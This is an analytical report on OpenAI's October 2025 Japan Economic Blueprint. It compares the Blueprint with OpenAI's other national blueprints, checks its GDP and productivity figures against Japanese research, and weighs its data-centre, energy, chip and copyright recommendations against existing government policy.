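# OpenAI's Japan Economic Blueprint and its policy recommendations

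## What is the Japan Economic Blueprint, and why did OpenAI publish it?

The Japan Economic Blueprint is a policy paper on how Japan could use artificial intelligence (AI) to revive its economic growth. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published it on 22 October 2025. The English version, OpenAI's *AI in Japan* (2025), has 18 pages and the Japanese version has 14, but both have the same chapters. Kazuya Okubo, OpenAI's Head of Policy and Partnerships, signed the foreword. He calls the paper a "living framework" in English and a "living proposal" (*ikita teiansho*) in Japanese, meaning that OpenAI expects to revise it.

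The Japan Economic Blueprint opens with an executive summary, followed by the macroeconomic case, in which OpenAI cites two Japanese research institutes to claim that AI could add more than 100 trillion yen, or as much as 16%, to Japan's GDP. The longest chapter, at seven pages, covers six sectors: manufacturing, medical and nursing care, education, public administration, science and finance. It consists mostly of examples, many of them very local, such as a chatbot in Fukuoka that recommends street food stalls in the Hakata dialect. The rest of the paper is one page on infrastructure and energy, two pages with six recommendations, and a conclusion.

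OpenAI groups its proposals under three "pillars". Inclusive access means policies and social systems that let everyone, from students to small firms and public bodies, take part in developing and using AI. Infrastructure means heavy investment in data centres and the clean power to run them. Education means teaching AI in schools and retraining adults of all ages. The name "inclusive access" is a little misleading, since the two measures under it are partnerships between Japanese and foreign organisations and a copyright regime that suits AI developers.

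In the English version's recommendations chapter, OpenAI writes that "we will provide subsidies and tax incentives" for data centres, which only a government can do. The Japanese sentence has no stated subject, as is normal in that language, so the "we" was probably added in translation. "Japan should" is the safer reading throughout the chapter.

### OpenAI's business in Japan

By October 2025 OpenAI had been in Japan for eighteen months. In April 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a Tokyo office, its first in Asia, with Tadao Nagasaki as president of the Japanese business, and offered local companies early access to a version of its GPT-4 model adapted to Japanese. The air-conditioner maker Daikin, the online retailer Rakuten and Toyota Connected were already using ChatGPT Enterprise, the corporate version of the chatbot. The city of Yokosuka had given ChatGPT to almost all its employees. According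 to OpenAI, 80% of them reported higher productivity.

SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment group, made a far larger commitment. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend $3 billion a year to deploy OpenAI's products across its own companies, which would get priority access in Japan to OpenAI's newest models (SoftBank Group, 2025). The two also agreed to set up an equally owned joint venture to sell a corporate AI package called "Cristal intelligence" to major Japanese companies. The venture opened on 5 November 2025, two weeks after the Blueprint came out. By then the product had been renamed "Crystal intelligence", and sales were planned for 2026 (SoftBank Group, 2025).

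As of March 2025, SoftBank also planned to buy a closed Sharp television-panel factory in Osaka for about 100 billion yen and convert it into a 150-megawatt data centre, one of the largest in Japan, according to Reuters' *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports*. The centre would run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) that SoftBank was developing with OpenAI.

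### A new AI law and a new prime minister

Japan passed its first general law on AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act, a few months before the Blueprint came out. The upper house approved the bill on 28 May 2025, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025), and it became Act No. 53 of 4 June. Much of the text, which Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) gives in English, covers how the government organizes its work on AI. It provides for a national AI plan and an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every cabinet minister.

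Japan's Cabinet Office justified the AI Promotion Act on the grounds that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were worried about it. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the Act deliberately avoids strict rules and penalties that might discourage investment, in line with the goal in a 2024 white paper of making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country".

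A company that trains large models and sells access to them has obvious reasons to like such a law. OpenAI mentions the Act only once, in the executive summary, grouping it with Japan's intellectual property rules and calling these policies "highly attractive to AI developers worldwide". It does not address the public worry that the Cabinet Office cited. Okubo even lists "public trust" among Japan's strengths, though the Japanese phrase, *shakaiteki shinrai*, is closer to trust in society than to trust in AI.

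On 21 October, the day before OpenAI published the Blueprint, both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, chose Sanae Takaichi as prime minister, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Designation of the Prime Minister* (2025). Her predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, had resigned in September after election losses. Takaichi won 237 of 465 votes in the lower house and took office at the head of a minority coalition, according to International IDEA's *Sanae Takaichi becomes Japan's first woman to serve as prime minister* (2025). She also took over as chair of the AI Strategic Headquarters. OpenAI had built the Blueprint around the plans of earlier cabinets, and neither language version mentions the change.

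### The other national blueprints

The Japan Economic Blueprint is one of a series. OpenAI published the first, for the United States, on 13 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). One for the European Union followed in April, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI lays out its grand AI blueprint for Europe*, and one for Australia, produced with the consultancy Mandala Partners, in July. South Korea's appeared on 23 October, a day after Japan's. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, signed the South Korean paper and was in Seoul for its release, where he met a vice minister to discuss data centres, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung of Science and ICT Discusses AI Data Center*. OpenAI published a second edition for the EU, *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), in January 2026.

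Parts of the papers follow a template. The Australian and Japanese forewords list nearly the same uses (doctors organising patient data, students on ChatGPT Edu, officials translating documents) and both use the phrase "inflection point". Only the number of users worldwide changes, from 500 million in July to 800 million in October. OpenAI also appeals to each country's own history. The American paper cites the car industry, which flourished in the United States while Britain required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every vehicle. The Japanese paper cites the Meiji Restoration (the nineteenth-century revolution that turned a feudal society into an industrial one), the boom after the Second World War and the Shinkansen bullet train.

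The requests to government differ more. OpenAI's *AI in America* presents AI as a race with China. It asks Washington to override state-level AI rules in some areas, back infrastructure projects with purchase commitments and credit support, and create zones with fast permits for power plants. It also proposes requiring AI companies to supply computing power to public universities. OpenAI's *AI in Australia* (2025) has a ten-point plan that includes tax incentives for businesses that adopt AI and new procurement rules. For Europe, OpenAI proposed 300% more computing capacity by 2030, a €1 billion fund for pilot projects, and basic AI training for 100 million people. The Japanese recommendations contain no new numerical targets. The only sum of money in them, 15 trillion yen in domestic semiconductor sales by 2030, is a goal the Japanese government had already set.

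OpenAI also offers different things to each country, and the contrast between Japan and Korea is the sharpest because their papers came out a day apart. In *AI in South Korea* (2025), OpenAI cites agreements of 1 October 2025 with Samsung and SK, two of the country's largest business groups. The chipmakers aim to raise memory production to 900,000 wafer starts a month for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. SK Telecom is to explore a data centre in Korea, and a memorandum with the science ministry covers possible sites outside the Seoul area. In the Australian paper, OpenAI makes a more modest offer of models that public agencies can run on their own premises. In the Japanese paper, it promises to work "hand in hand" with government, industry and academia but attaches no project, investment or sum to that promise.

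The Korean paper, unlike the Japanese one, also discusses how far a country should rely on foreign AI. OpenAI recommends a "dual-track" strategy in which Korea would build sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing that it can develop and run without depending on foreign suppliers, while also buying the most advanced systems from companies such as OpenAI. In the full paper, OpenAI warns of "overdependence" and advises against starting such partnerships in areas integral to national security. OpenAI has a stake in how Korea balances the two, but Korean officials can at least see the trade-off in the paper. OpenAI writes that Japan cannot build a resilient supply chain alone and needs domestic and international partners, but it does not discuss what Japan might lose by relying on them.

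The Japanese paper is thinnest on security and safety. The American paper has a chapter on competitiveness and security. Its central proposal is that companies would volunteer to work with the government on testing their models, with help from experts who can see classified intelligence on threats, and in return federal law would shield them from state rules on the same risks. OpenAI also wants to limit exports of the most capable models to adversary nations, and it lists steps that AI companies should take to combat child sexual abuse material and to mark AI-generated images, sound and video with their origin. The Australian paper has a single paragraph on cyber threats, foreign interference and misuse, which calls for safeguards on uses such as autonomous weapons. The Korean paper deals mostly with operational measures such as staged releases that engineers can reverse, controlled trials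 and human oversight in hospitals.

The Japan Economic Blueprint mentions the risks of AI in passing. On finance, it refers to hallucination, when a model presents false statements as fact, and to information leaks, and OpenAI advises following the guidance of Japan's financial regulator. On education, it acknowledges that students may rely too much on AI and recommends that they check its output. None of its six recommendations concerns testing models, preventing misuse or protecting children. OpenAI's American economic blueprint covers these subjects, although an economic paper need not.

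The Japan paper differs most clearly from the others on copyright. OpenAI asks in the American paper for assurance that AI can learn from publicly available information "just like humans do", and in the Australian one for copyright law to be updated "to accelerate AI development". Japanese law already permits many uses of published works for AI training without the owner's permission, and OpenAI asks the government to keep this flexible system, add clearer guidelines, and present the result to other countries as a "Japan model". Three months earlier in the series, OpenAI had already advised Australia to borrow from "pro-innovation democracies like Singapore and Japan".

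### Stated motive and commercial interest

In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the Blueprint to a commitment to Japan's long-term prosperity and leadership in AI. In the foreword, Okubo also cites the company's mission to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) for the benefit of all humanity. No published document shows how OpenAI weighed these aims against its business interests, though the two can align. OpenAI has a business interest in each of the Blueprint's three pillars.

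The education pillar could affect demand for OpenAI's products. OpenAI recommends AI teaching across the school system and a large retraining programme for adults, and it names two of its own products, ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT Study Mode, as tools for students. OpenAI also reports, without citing a source, that more than three in four ChatGPT users in Japan are under 25. It owns half of a joint venture with SoftBank that would benefit from wider use of AI at work.

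OpenAI asks for public money to attract private investment in data centres. It had written in its American paper that demand for computing power far outstrips supply, so it would gain from almost any new capacity it could use. But the proposal doesn't closely match its known plans in Japan, because the subsidies are for hubs in rural areas and SoftBank's site is a former factory in Osaka.

OpenAI's own interest is most direct in the copyright proposal, which the Blueprint lists under inclusive access. OpenAI trains its models on very large amounts of text and images, and a law that lets it do so without asking each owner saves it money and reduces its legal risk. The Blueprint presents the same law as a way to attract foreign talent and companies to Japan, which may well be right, but OpenAI is one of those companies.

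A reader in Tokyo would have needed to know much of this context already. The Korean paper describes the Samsung and SK agreements at length, but the Japanese paper never names SoftBank.

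## How does it describe Japan's economic and demographic problems, and do its figures hold up?

The Blueprint treats Japan's weak growth as a productivity problem. OpenAI expects the country's future to depend on getting more value out of the workers and factories it has, rather than on adding more. It measures this with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain.

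OpenAI cites three scenarios from the Cabinet Office. In the baseline case, total factor productivity (TFP) grows by about 0.5% a year, the recent average. In the middle case, it grows by about 1.1%, the average of the past 40 years. In the most ambitious case, it returns to the 1.4% of the years before deflation set in, and real GDP grows by about 2% a year. According to OpenAI, the government's economic council sees new technology and innovation as the way to close the gap. OpenAI concludes that AI will "strongly support" the most ambitious goals.

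The baseline and the most ambitious case differ by 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, which would make output about 9% larger after ten years. The Blueprint does not estimate how much of that difference AI could supply. The government later assumed, in June 2026, that faster adoption of AI would add 0.2 points a year to TFP growth, according to Tamura, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) in *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？* ("How will the use of AI change Japan's economy?"), a report from the Daiwa Institute of Research. That is less than a quarter of the difference, though it excludes whatever AI would add at the ordinary pace of adoption.

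### An ageing country without a population forecast

The Blueprint discusses ageing mostly in its chapter on sectors, as a series of practical problems. Small factories cannot find enough workers, and OpenAI cites a metal fabricator in Osaka that used AI to cut inspection costs by 25%. Care homes lose staff partly because the work is physically hard. OpenAI recommends sensors that reduce night patrols and wearable "muscle suits" that protect carers' backs, though it doesn't say the suits use AI. It also hopes AI can hold down the cost of medical and nursing care.

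OpenAI mentions dementia in the passage on drug trials, writing that one in three people over 65 has some cognitive impairment and calling Japan "the world's most rapidly aging society". The Japanese version, *日本のAI*, is closer to "the society where ageing is most advanced", which describes how old the population is rather than how fast it is ageing.

The chapter on growth mentions none of this, and neither version contains a projection of the population or the workforce. The omission is strange because a shrinking workforce is probably OpenAI's best argument. If Japan will have fewer workers, growth has to come from productivity. Mizuho Bank (2025) says that without productivity gains, Japan's labour shortage may exceed 18 million people by 2050. *Japan's AI Opportunity*, a report on the same subject by the consultancy Public First, mentions the shrinking workforce in its opening lines.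 It estimates that AI could fill 41% of the potential labour shortage from ageing.

A workforce projection would also have helped readers interpret the growth figures. GDP is output per worker multiplied by the number of workers. If AI raised output per worker by 0.5% a year while the number of workers fell by 0.5% a year, GDP would stay roughly flat. Japan would still be better off than without AI.

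### The 140 trillion yen and the 16.2%

The blueprint's main figures come from two analyses that OpenAI calls independent. Mizuho Research & Technologies estimated that full use of AI could "cumulatively" raise Japan's GDP by 140 trillion yen. The Daiwa Institute of Research estimated that generative AI alone could raise real GDP by 16.2%. OpenAI says the two used different methods but "reached the same conclusion", a gain of nearly one-sixth of the economy.

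The two numbers probably do not measure the same thing. The Japanese version uses *ruikei*, the ordinary word for a running total, which suggests that Mizuho added up each year's extra output. OpenAI does not say in the text how many years the total covers. Over ten years, 140 trillion yen would average 14 trillion a year, a little over 2% of Japan's GDP of about 600 trillion yen. The gains would presumably start small and grow. If they rose in equal steps, they would reach about 25 trillion yen in the tenth year, or roughly 4% of GDP.

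Daiwa's 16.2% is a change in the level of GDP. Once the economy reached that level, it would produce nearly 100 trillion yen more each year than it otherwise would. Comparing this annual gain with a total built up over many years makes no sense, and the claim that 140 trillion yen is more than half of South Korea's annual GDP has the same flaw.

*Ruikei* may instead mean here that GDP would end up 140 trillion yen higher in a single year. Even then, the increase would be about 23% of GDP, so only Daiwa's figure fits the one-sixth claim.

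OpenAI also gives no date for the 16.2%. Spread over ten years, it would mean about 1.5% of extra growth a year, and over twenty years, about half that.

The figure comes from *生成 AI が日本経済に与える影響の計量分析* ("A quantitative analysis of generative AI's impact on the Japanese economy"), which Daiwa published in November 2024. Tamura and colleagues, who reuse its model, explain that the two economists who built it, Tanaka and Nitta, divided the labour market into occupations that generative AI can easily replace and occupations that it cannot. They then fed in a rise in labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) and calculated its effect on each group. In the model, people can lose and find jobs within their group but cannot move between groups. The GDP result can be no more reliable than the productivity gain the economists put in.

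Daiwa says in its subtitle that generative AI will promote growth but may widen inequality, and that retraining will be key. OpenAI quotes the growth figure and proposes retraining, but leaves out the warning about inequality.

### The 8.8% productivity gap

OpenAI cites research that Japanese firms using AI are 8.8% more productive than firms that do not. The research is Morikawa (2024), *日本企業・労働者のAI利用と生産性* ("AI use and productivity among Japanese firms and workers"), a discussion paper from the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a government-affiliated institute.

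Morikawa surveyed firms with at least 50 regular employees, in manufacturing and other industries. He received 2,535 responses in early 2019, 3,125 in late 2021 and 1,377 around the end of 2023. The firms reported whether they used AI and decided for themselves what counted as AI. Morikawa calculated each firm's TFP from official company data and compared users with non-users, controlling for broad industry, firm size and survey year. The TFP gap was 8.8% for AI, 8.0% for big data and 2.9% for robots.

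Morikawa says in the same passage that this is only a cross-sectional correlation. It compares different firms, so it cannot show that AI made any of them more productive. Productive firms may be quicker to adopt AI, and the AI users in his survey were also larger and employed more graduates. In a footnote, he reports a stricter test with firm fixed effects, which removes lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. The gap is not statistically significant in that test. The paper therefore gives no good evidence that AI raised productivity, but it doesn't rule out an effect, since only 647 firms answered all three surveys and the three rounds included only about 450 responses from AI users.

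The dates are another, perhaps worse, problem. The official data ended in fiscal 2021, so for firms that answered in late 2023, Morikawa had to use productivity figures from two years earlier. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so generative AI, which is what OpenAI sells, can hardly explain the 8.8%.

OpenAI repeats the number accurately but goes too far in presenting the gap as the company-level source of the gains for the whole economy. Morikawa also asked about jobs, but the Blueprint omits those results. Among firms that used AI, more expected it to reduce their workforce in the long run than to increase it, though many expected it to raise wages. Yet these firms also forecast faster headcount growth over the next five years than non-users did, perhaps because they expect to grow for other reasons.

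Stronger evidence from Japan existed. In his review of earlier research, Morikawa describes a study of taxi drivers by Kanazawa and colleagues, who found that an AI tool raised productivity by about 5% on average by cutting the time drivers spent looking for passengers. Less skilled drivers gained more. The study covers only one narrow job, but it was designed to find cause and effect.

### Later and smaller estimates

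Morikawa has since tried to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy by asking workers how much time it saves them. Morikawa (2024), *人工知能の生産性に対するマクロ経済効果* ("The macroeconomic effect of artificial intelligence on productivity"), found that about 8% of workers used AI in their jobs and calculated that this had raised Japan's labour productivity by 0.5% to 0.6%. Morikawa (2025) put the figure at 0.4% after correcting for who had answered the survey. He also estimated that productivity would rise by another 1.3% if the people who expected to start using AI at work gained as much as current users. Over five years, that would be 0.2 to 0.3 points a year.

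These estimates depend on workers' own impressions and count only time saved on existing work. They are far below 16.2%, but Morikawa points out that Japan's potential growth rate is only about 0.5% a year, so even a gain this size would be worth having.

Tamura and colleagues looked further ahead, to 2034, building on work by Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, who essentially multiply three numbers. The first is how much AI improves a worker's productivity on suitable tasks, which they put at 30%. The second is the share of tasks that are suitable, about half in Japan for generative AI. The third is the share of firms that have fully adopted AI, which reaches about 25% by 2034 in the middle scenario. The result is a productivity gain of just under 4% over the decade. The full OECD calculation has more steps and gives 0.5 percentage points a year, or about 5% in total.

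Tamura and colleagues then added "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the real world. Including it raises the share of suitable tasks from about half to 80%.

| Scenario for Japan | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, low | 0.2 | 2% |
| OECD, middle (also the base case of Tamura and colleagues) | 0.5 | 5% |
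| OECD, high | 0.8 | 8% |
| Tamura and colleagues, with robots | 0.9 | 9% |
| Tamura and colleagues, with robots and faster adoption | 1.5 | 16% |

Only the fastest scenario comes near the Blueprint's 16.2%, and mostly by coincidence. That scenario includes robots, whereas OpenAI attributes its figure to generative AI alone. It also measures labour productivity, which will rise faster than GDP if the workforce shrinks. Public First's estimate falls in between, at 53 trillion yen, or 9% of gross value added (GDP before taxes and subsidies on products).

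All of the scenarios assume that Japanese firms will adopt AI much faster than they have so far. In 2024, only 1.9% had fully adopted it, meaning they had built it into their core operations. This was the lowest rate in the G7, according to Tamura and colleagues. The rate would have to rise about thirteenfold in ten years to reach the middle scenario and about twentyfold, to 40%, to reach the fastest.

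OpenAI is more optimistic here, citing the consultancy BCG for the claim that Japanese companies are among the most willing in the world to invest in AI. But Tamura and colleagues found that Japan ranked fifth in the G7 for actual AI investment relative to GDP, and near the bottom for spending on staff training and on reorganising work, which firms often need before they benefit from a new technology. They also cite a 2026 government survey in which 12.8% of Japanese managers expected generative AI to have no particular effect on their company, compared with fewer than 10% in the United States, Germany and China.

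Economists broadly agree with OpenAI that AI will raise productivity, but their estimates of how much vary widely. The American estimates that Tamura and colleagues collected range from 0.1 percentage points a year (the economist Daron Acemoglu) to 1.5 (Hatzius and colleagues). The 16.2% figure is not necessarily too high. The OECD method assumes a fixed 30% gain on suitable tasks, so the result will be larger if AI systems help more than that or do whole jobs on their own.

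### Who might lose

Tamura and colleagues also estimated what would happen to jobs and wages. They counted 22% of Japan's workers in occupations that generative AI could easily replace, mostly clerical ones, and another 12% in occupations that robots could replace, such as carrying, cleaning, packing and some factory work.

In every scenario, GDP and average wages rise and unemployment falls across the economy as a whole. In the fastest scenario, however, wages in the two vulnerable groups fall by 0.4% to 0.6% a year, and the number of unemployed people in them rises by 0.5% to 0.7% a year. The effect on unemployment is tiny in absolute terms. After ten years, about 40,000 more people from these groups would be out of work, while unemployment among everyone else would fall by about 80,000.

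Pay changes much more. Workers whom robots could replace now earn 64% as much as workers in safer occupations, and in the fastest scenario this falls to 54% within ten years. Clerical workers go from earning 10% more than workers in safer occupations to earning 10% less. The model probably overstates these losses because workers in it cannot move to a different kind of job. Tamura and colleagues advise allowing a wide margin of error when reading the results.

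The jobs that robots could take over employ a relatively high share of older people, and Tamura and colleagues note that these jobs have probably served as a fallback for people past retirement age. This complicates the Blueprint's account of ageing, in which AI fills jobs that Japan has too few people to do. Older workers, such as a 68-year-old cleaner, may see robots as a threat to their jobs. OpenAI acknowledges that AI may "transform" some people's jobs, but it does not estimate how many people that would affect or what would happen to their pay.

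### Smaller figures

Several of the Blueprint's minor figures also have problems. For example, it says Japan has 3.36 million small and medium-sized manufacturers, far more than Germany, but its conclusion gives the same number for small and medium-sized enterprises in general. Both cannot be right, because many small businesses are not manufacturers. The figure is almost certainly the total for all industries. The Japanese version has the same mistake, so it is not a translation error.

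The claim about osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, is harder to assess. OpenAI writes that preventing people from needing care because of it could save about 1.5 trillion yen a year, or 13% of what Japan spends on nursing care. The arithmetic is correct. OpenAI presents the sum as an indication of "the scale of the impact AI could have", but the savings are supposed to come from medical technologies that use "AI and other technologies", and it does not say how much would be due to AI. At most, the figure is what Japan would save if all such cases were prevented, with or without AI.

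OpenAI puts the effect of Fukuoka's street food stalls on the local economy at 10.5 billion yen, then calls the city's chatbot project an example of "creating new economic value". But the 10.5 billion yen is the effect of the stalls themselves, which would presumably have plenty of customers without a chatbot. OpenAI also says that AI has raised the success rate of new drugs, citing a tool that predicts with 79% accuracy which drugs will move on to the final stage of trials. Such a tool can help a company drop weak candidates early, but it doesn't make any given drug more likely to succeed.

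The Japan Economic Blueprint claims, without citing a source, that more than three in four Japanese ChatGPT users are under 25. OpenAI is well placed to know, but it does not say whether it counted accounts or people, over what period, or how it determined their ages. Young people do use AI more. In a 2023 survey of 13,150 workers aged 20 and over, Morikawa found the highest use among those in their twenties and thirties. But if the claim is true, it fits poorly with the Blueprint's case for growth, because many of ChatGPT's users in Japan would still be at school or university, and AI cannot raise their productivity at work until they have jobs.

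## What does it ask Japan to do?

The Blueprint makes two recommendations on computing and energy, two on rules and partnerships, and two on education. Japan already had policies in all of these areas by October 2025, and OpenAI mostly asks the government to do more of the same. The importance of each recommendation therefore depends on how much it would add to existing policy.

### Data centres and power

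OpenAI's first recommendation is to speed up "watt-bit collaboration", the Japanese policy of planning data centres and their power supply together. The company wants data centres and renewable power plants built at the same time, with subsidies and tax breaks to draw private investors to data centre hubs in rural areas. The money would come partly from GX Economy Transition Bonds.

These bonds belong to the government's "green transformation" (GX) programme, which aims to cut industrial emissions while keeping the economy growing. Its main strategy is the GX2040 Vision, which the cabinet approved in February 2025. The government plans to issue 20 trillion yen of bonds over ten years and had issued about 3 trillion by August 2025, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *GXをめぐる情勢と今後の取組について* (2025) ("The situation around GX and future work"). It intends to repay them from carbon pricing, which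 will include a levy on fossil fuels from fiscal 2028 and emission permits that power companies must buy from fiscal 2033. Data centres use a lot of electricity, so they would probably repay some of their subsidies through their electricity bills.

To show the need, OpenAI cites two official forecasts. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) expects Japan's data centre market to exceed 5 trillion yen by 2028. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) expects new data centres and chip factories to raise national power demand by about 5.8% by fiscal 2034. That is only about 0.6% a year, but it is difficult to manage because so much of the growth comes from data centres, which tend to be built in the same few places. The property company CBRE, in *Generative AI and Data Center Decentralization #1* (2025), projects that data centres will use 15 times as much power in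 2034 as they do now.

Most of Japan's data centres are around Tokyo and Osaka, close to customers and network connections. Large projects in Greater Tokyo can wait years, in some cases nearly a decade, for their full power allocation, according to the law firm Freshfields. Data centre companies were applying for connections in central Tokyo while solar farms and batteries were being built elsewhere, according to the minutes of the first meeting of the government's watt-bit council in March 2025. Members said that strengthening the main lines between these areas takes a long time. According to the site Energy Tracker Asia, data centres take one to two years to build, while power facilities take one to 15.

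Bringing more electricity to Tokyo means building high-voltage lines, and grid companies struggle to find the land, materials and construction crews. Putting data centres where electricity is available mostly means laying optical fibre, which is generally quicker and cheaper, according to MIC and METI's *ワット・ビット連携官民懇談会取りまとめ1.0（案）* (2025), the draft of the council's first report.

Data also takes longer to arrive from a distant data centre. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres from Tokyo adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip, plus any delay from equipment along the way. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice. No user is waiting while a model trains, and CBRE says AI data centres generally tolerate such delays better than others. Robots and live video analysis need faster responses, and MIC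 and METI expect smaller local data centres to serve them.

The bigger delay is in construction. The ministries want several new clusters of about a gigawatt each, on a timeline that runs into the late 2030s. Using existing lines would be faster, and the grid around Tokyo may have up to 5 gigawatts of spare capacity, enough for more than 30 data centres the size of the one SoftBank planned in Osaka. According to MIC's record of the council members' views, nearly all of it is in Chiba and Tochigi, within 100 kilometres of the city centre. For the next few years, the best sites may be there rather than in central Tokyo or the deep countryside.

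The government's GX2040 Vision reaches a similar conclusion. The government would first put data centres in places that already have facilities, such as telephone exchanges, old factory sites and land next to thermal power stations that could switch to cleaner fuel later. It would then steer them towards areas where it expects new power infrastructure. OpenAI's blueprint leaves out the first stage and starts with rural hubs.

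Japan had also started on much of what OpenAI recommends. It already ran two subsidy programmes to spread data centres to the regions, and the GX2040 Vision foresaw using the bonds for this purpose. On 26 August 2025, two months before the Blueprint, the government invited local authorities to propose sites for "GX Strategic Regions", one type of which is a data centre cluster. Under the Cabinet Secretariat's criteria, a site should be able to reach gigawatt scale in about ten years and have at least 30 hectares of land, a low risk of floods and earthquakes, and a plan for gaining local residents' support. OpenAI does not mention the scheme. The tax breaks OpenAI recommends may be new, since the Vision's chapter on industrial sites proposes none for data centres.

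The Blueprint also leaves out the conditions. Before paying for a data centre with bond money, the government wants to see:

- a plan for thorough improvements in energy efficiency
- a plan to secure low-carbon power, though certificates and credits count
- a benefit to Japan's computing industry or to domestic investment
- support for AI uses that make customers more competitive and cut emissions
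- efficient use of the grid, for example by building near a substation with room to spare

MIC and METI also describe a draft efficiency rule that would require data centres built from fiscal 2029 to cut their total power use to 1.3 times that of their computing equipment within two years of opening. A developer who read only the Blueprint would expect Japanese funding to be easier to get than it was.

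OpenAI uses the term "watt-bit" differently from the ministries, defining the bits as data centres. METI's *Report 1.0 of the Public-Private Advisory Council on Watt-Bit Collaboration Published* (2025) describes a collaboration between electricity and telecommunications companies, prompted by data centres. The difference affects what gets built. Along with power lines, the ministries plan fibre networks, undersea cables and internet exchange points, none of which the Blueprint covers.

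### Renewables, but no nuclear power

OpenAI writes that the GX2040 Vision would guide data centres to areas "rich in renewable energy". The government's term, areas rich in decarbonised power (*datsutanso dengen*), is broader because it includes nuclear power. A map in the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *GX Policy* shows nuclear plants alongside offshore wind farms. The Blueprint does not mention nuclear power in its English or Japanese version.

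The government's GX2040 Vision says Japan must make the most of both renewables and nuclear power rather than choose between them. It also says nuclear plants particularly suit data centres, because both run at a steady rate all day. The official targets for 2040 are 40–50% renewables, 20% nuclear and 30–40% thermal power, according to the campaign group Japan Beyond Coal in *Cabinet approves 7th Strategic Energy Plan, Plan for Global Warming Countermeasures*.

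OpenAI does not explain why it left out nuclear power. The subject has been sensitive in Japan since the Fukushima accident in 2011, and a foreign company may have preferred to avoid it. But a renewables-only plan is harder to carry out than the government's, because solar output stops at night and a data centre that relied on it would need batteries or another source of power.

### Chips as a national project

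The second recommendation is to treat semiconductors, data centres and energy networks as one national project. OpenAI calls their integration "the most important issue for economic security". It supports the government's target of more than 15 trillion yen in annual sales by 2030 for companies that make chips in Japan, about three times the 2020 level.

Japan was already spending heavily on chips and AI. The government had designated semiconductors as critical products under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, which lets it subsidise their production. In November 2024 it announced more than 10 trillion yen of support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. It was backing Rapidus, a new Japanese company that aims to make advanced chips, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's factories in Kumamoto.

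The only new idea in this recommendation is to run the three industries as a single project. OpenAI does not say which ministry would lead it or what the government would do differently. The Japanese term for "national project" in this passage is *kokka jigyō*, which OpenAI says the government already applies to chips. The rest of the recommendation, on where to put data centres and renewable power plants, repeats the first recommendation.

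### Partnerships

The third recommendation is the vaguest. OpenAI wants Japan to encourage open partnerships among domestic and foreign companies, universities and research institutes, so that "technology, human resources, and data work together across borders". It hopes this will help attract skilled people and companies. It does not suggest a visa, a research fund or a tax rule. In 2023 Japan created fast-track visas for highly paid specialists and for graduates of leading universities, but the Blueprint does not say whether they work.

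The government's GX2040 Vision had made the same general argument. It warns against excessive self-reliance, urges Japan to attract technology and talent from abroad, and, like OpenAI, cites the Meiji period as a precedent. But it also calls for data centres in Japan so that the country depends less on foreign computing power and does not rely on other countries to store and process important data. OpenAI's call for data to move across borders could conflict with that aim. To be useful, the recommendation needed to specify which data should move and which should stay in Japan.

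### Copyright

The fourth recommendation is for Japan to keep its flexible copyright rules, clarify them, and promote them abroad as a "Japan model" that balances innovation with the protection of creators.

The flexibility comes mainly from Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since January 2019. It lets anyone use a work without permission, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings the work expresses, as someone reading a novel does. The article names data analysis as an example of a permitted use, which includes copying a million novels to extract statistical patterns from their sentences. Both companies and researchers can rely on it. Unlike the EU's exception for commercial data mining, it gives copyright owners no general right to opt out.

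Article 30-4 does not apply to uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, considering the type and purpose of the work and how it is used. The law leaves open what counts as unreasonable.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs tried to clarify what counts as unreasonable harm in its "General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan", which an expert committee completed in March 2024. The clearest case is when a developer trains on a copy of a database without paying for it, even though the owner sells it for data analysis, because the owner loses a sale. Bypassing a website's block on automated copying may also fall outside the exception if the owner is likely to sell the contents as such a database. Competition from AI works in a similar style is generally not enough, because copyright protects particular expressions and not styles, though some committee members disagreed.

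The General Understanding also covers developers who have more than one purpose. Someone who trains a model on one illustrator's pictures so that it will reproduce recognisable parts of them is partly aiming at enjoyment, and so loses the protection of Article 30-4. Even when the training was legal, publishing a picture from a model can infringe copyright if the picture closely resembles an existing work and derives from it.

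The document is not binding, and Japanese courts had decided very little by October 2025. The newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi had sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, only that August. OpenAI's concern about legal uncertainty is therefore reasonable. But OpenAI does not say which questions the new guidelines should answer, and the agency had already published a checklist for developers, users and rights holders in July 2024.

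More detailed guidelines could help either developers or creators. A guideline that listed which databases are off limits would reassure developers, while one that required them to disclose their training data would mainly help creators. The blueprint offers creators nothing specific, such as payment, disclosure or a way to opt out, so half of OpenAI's "Japan model" is missing. OpenAI's launch of its video generator Sora 2, three weeks before the blueprint, had started a dispute with Japanese rights holders over these issues.

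### Schools and retraining

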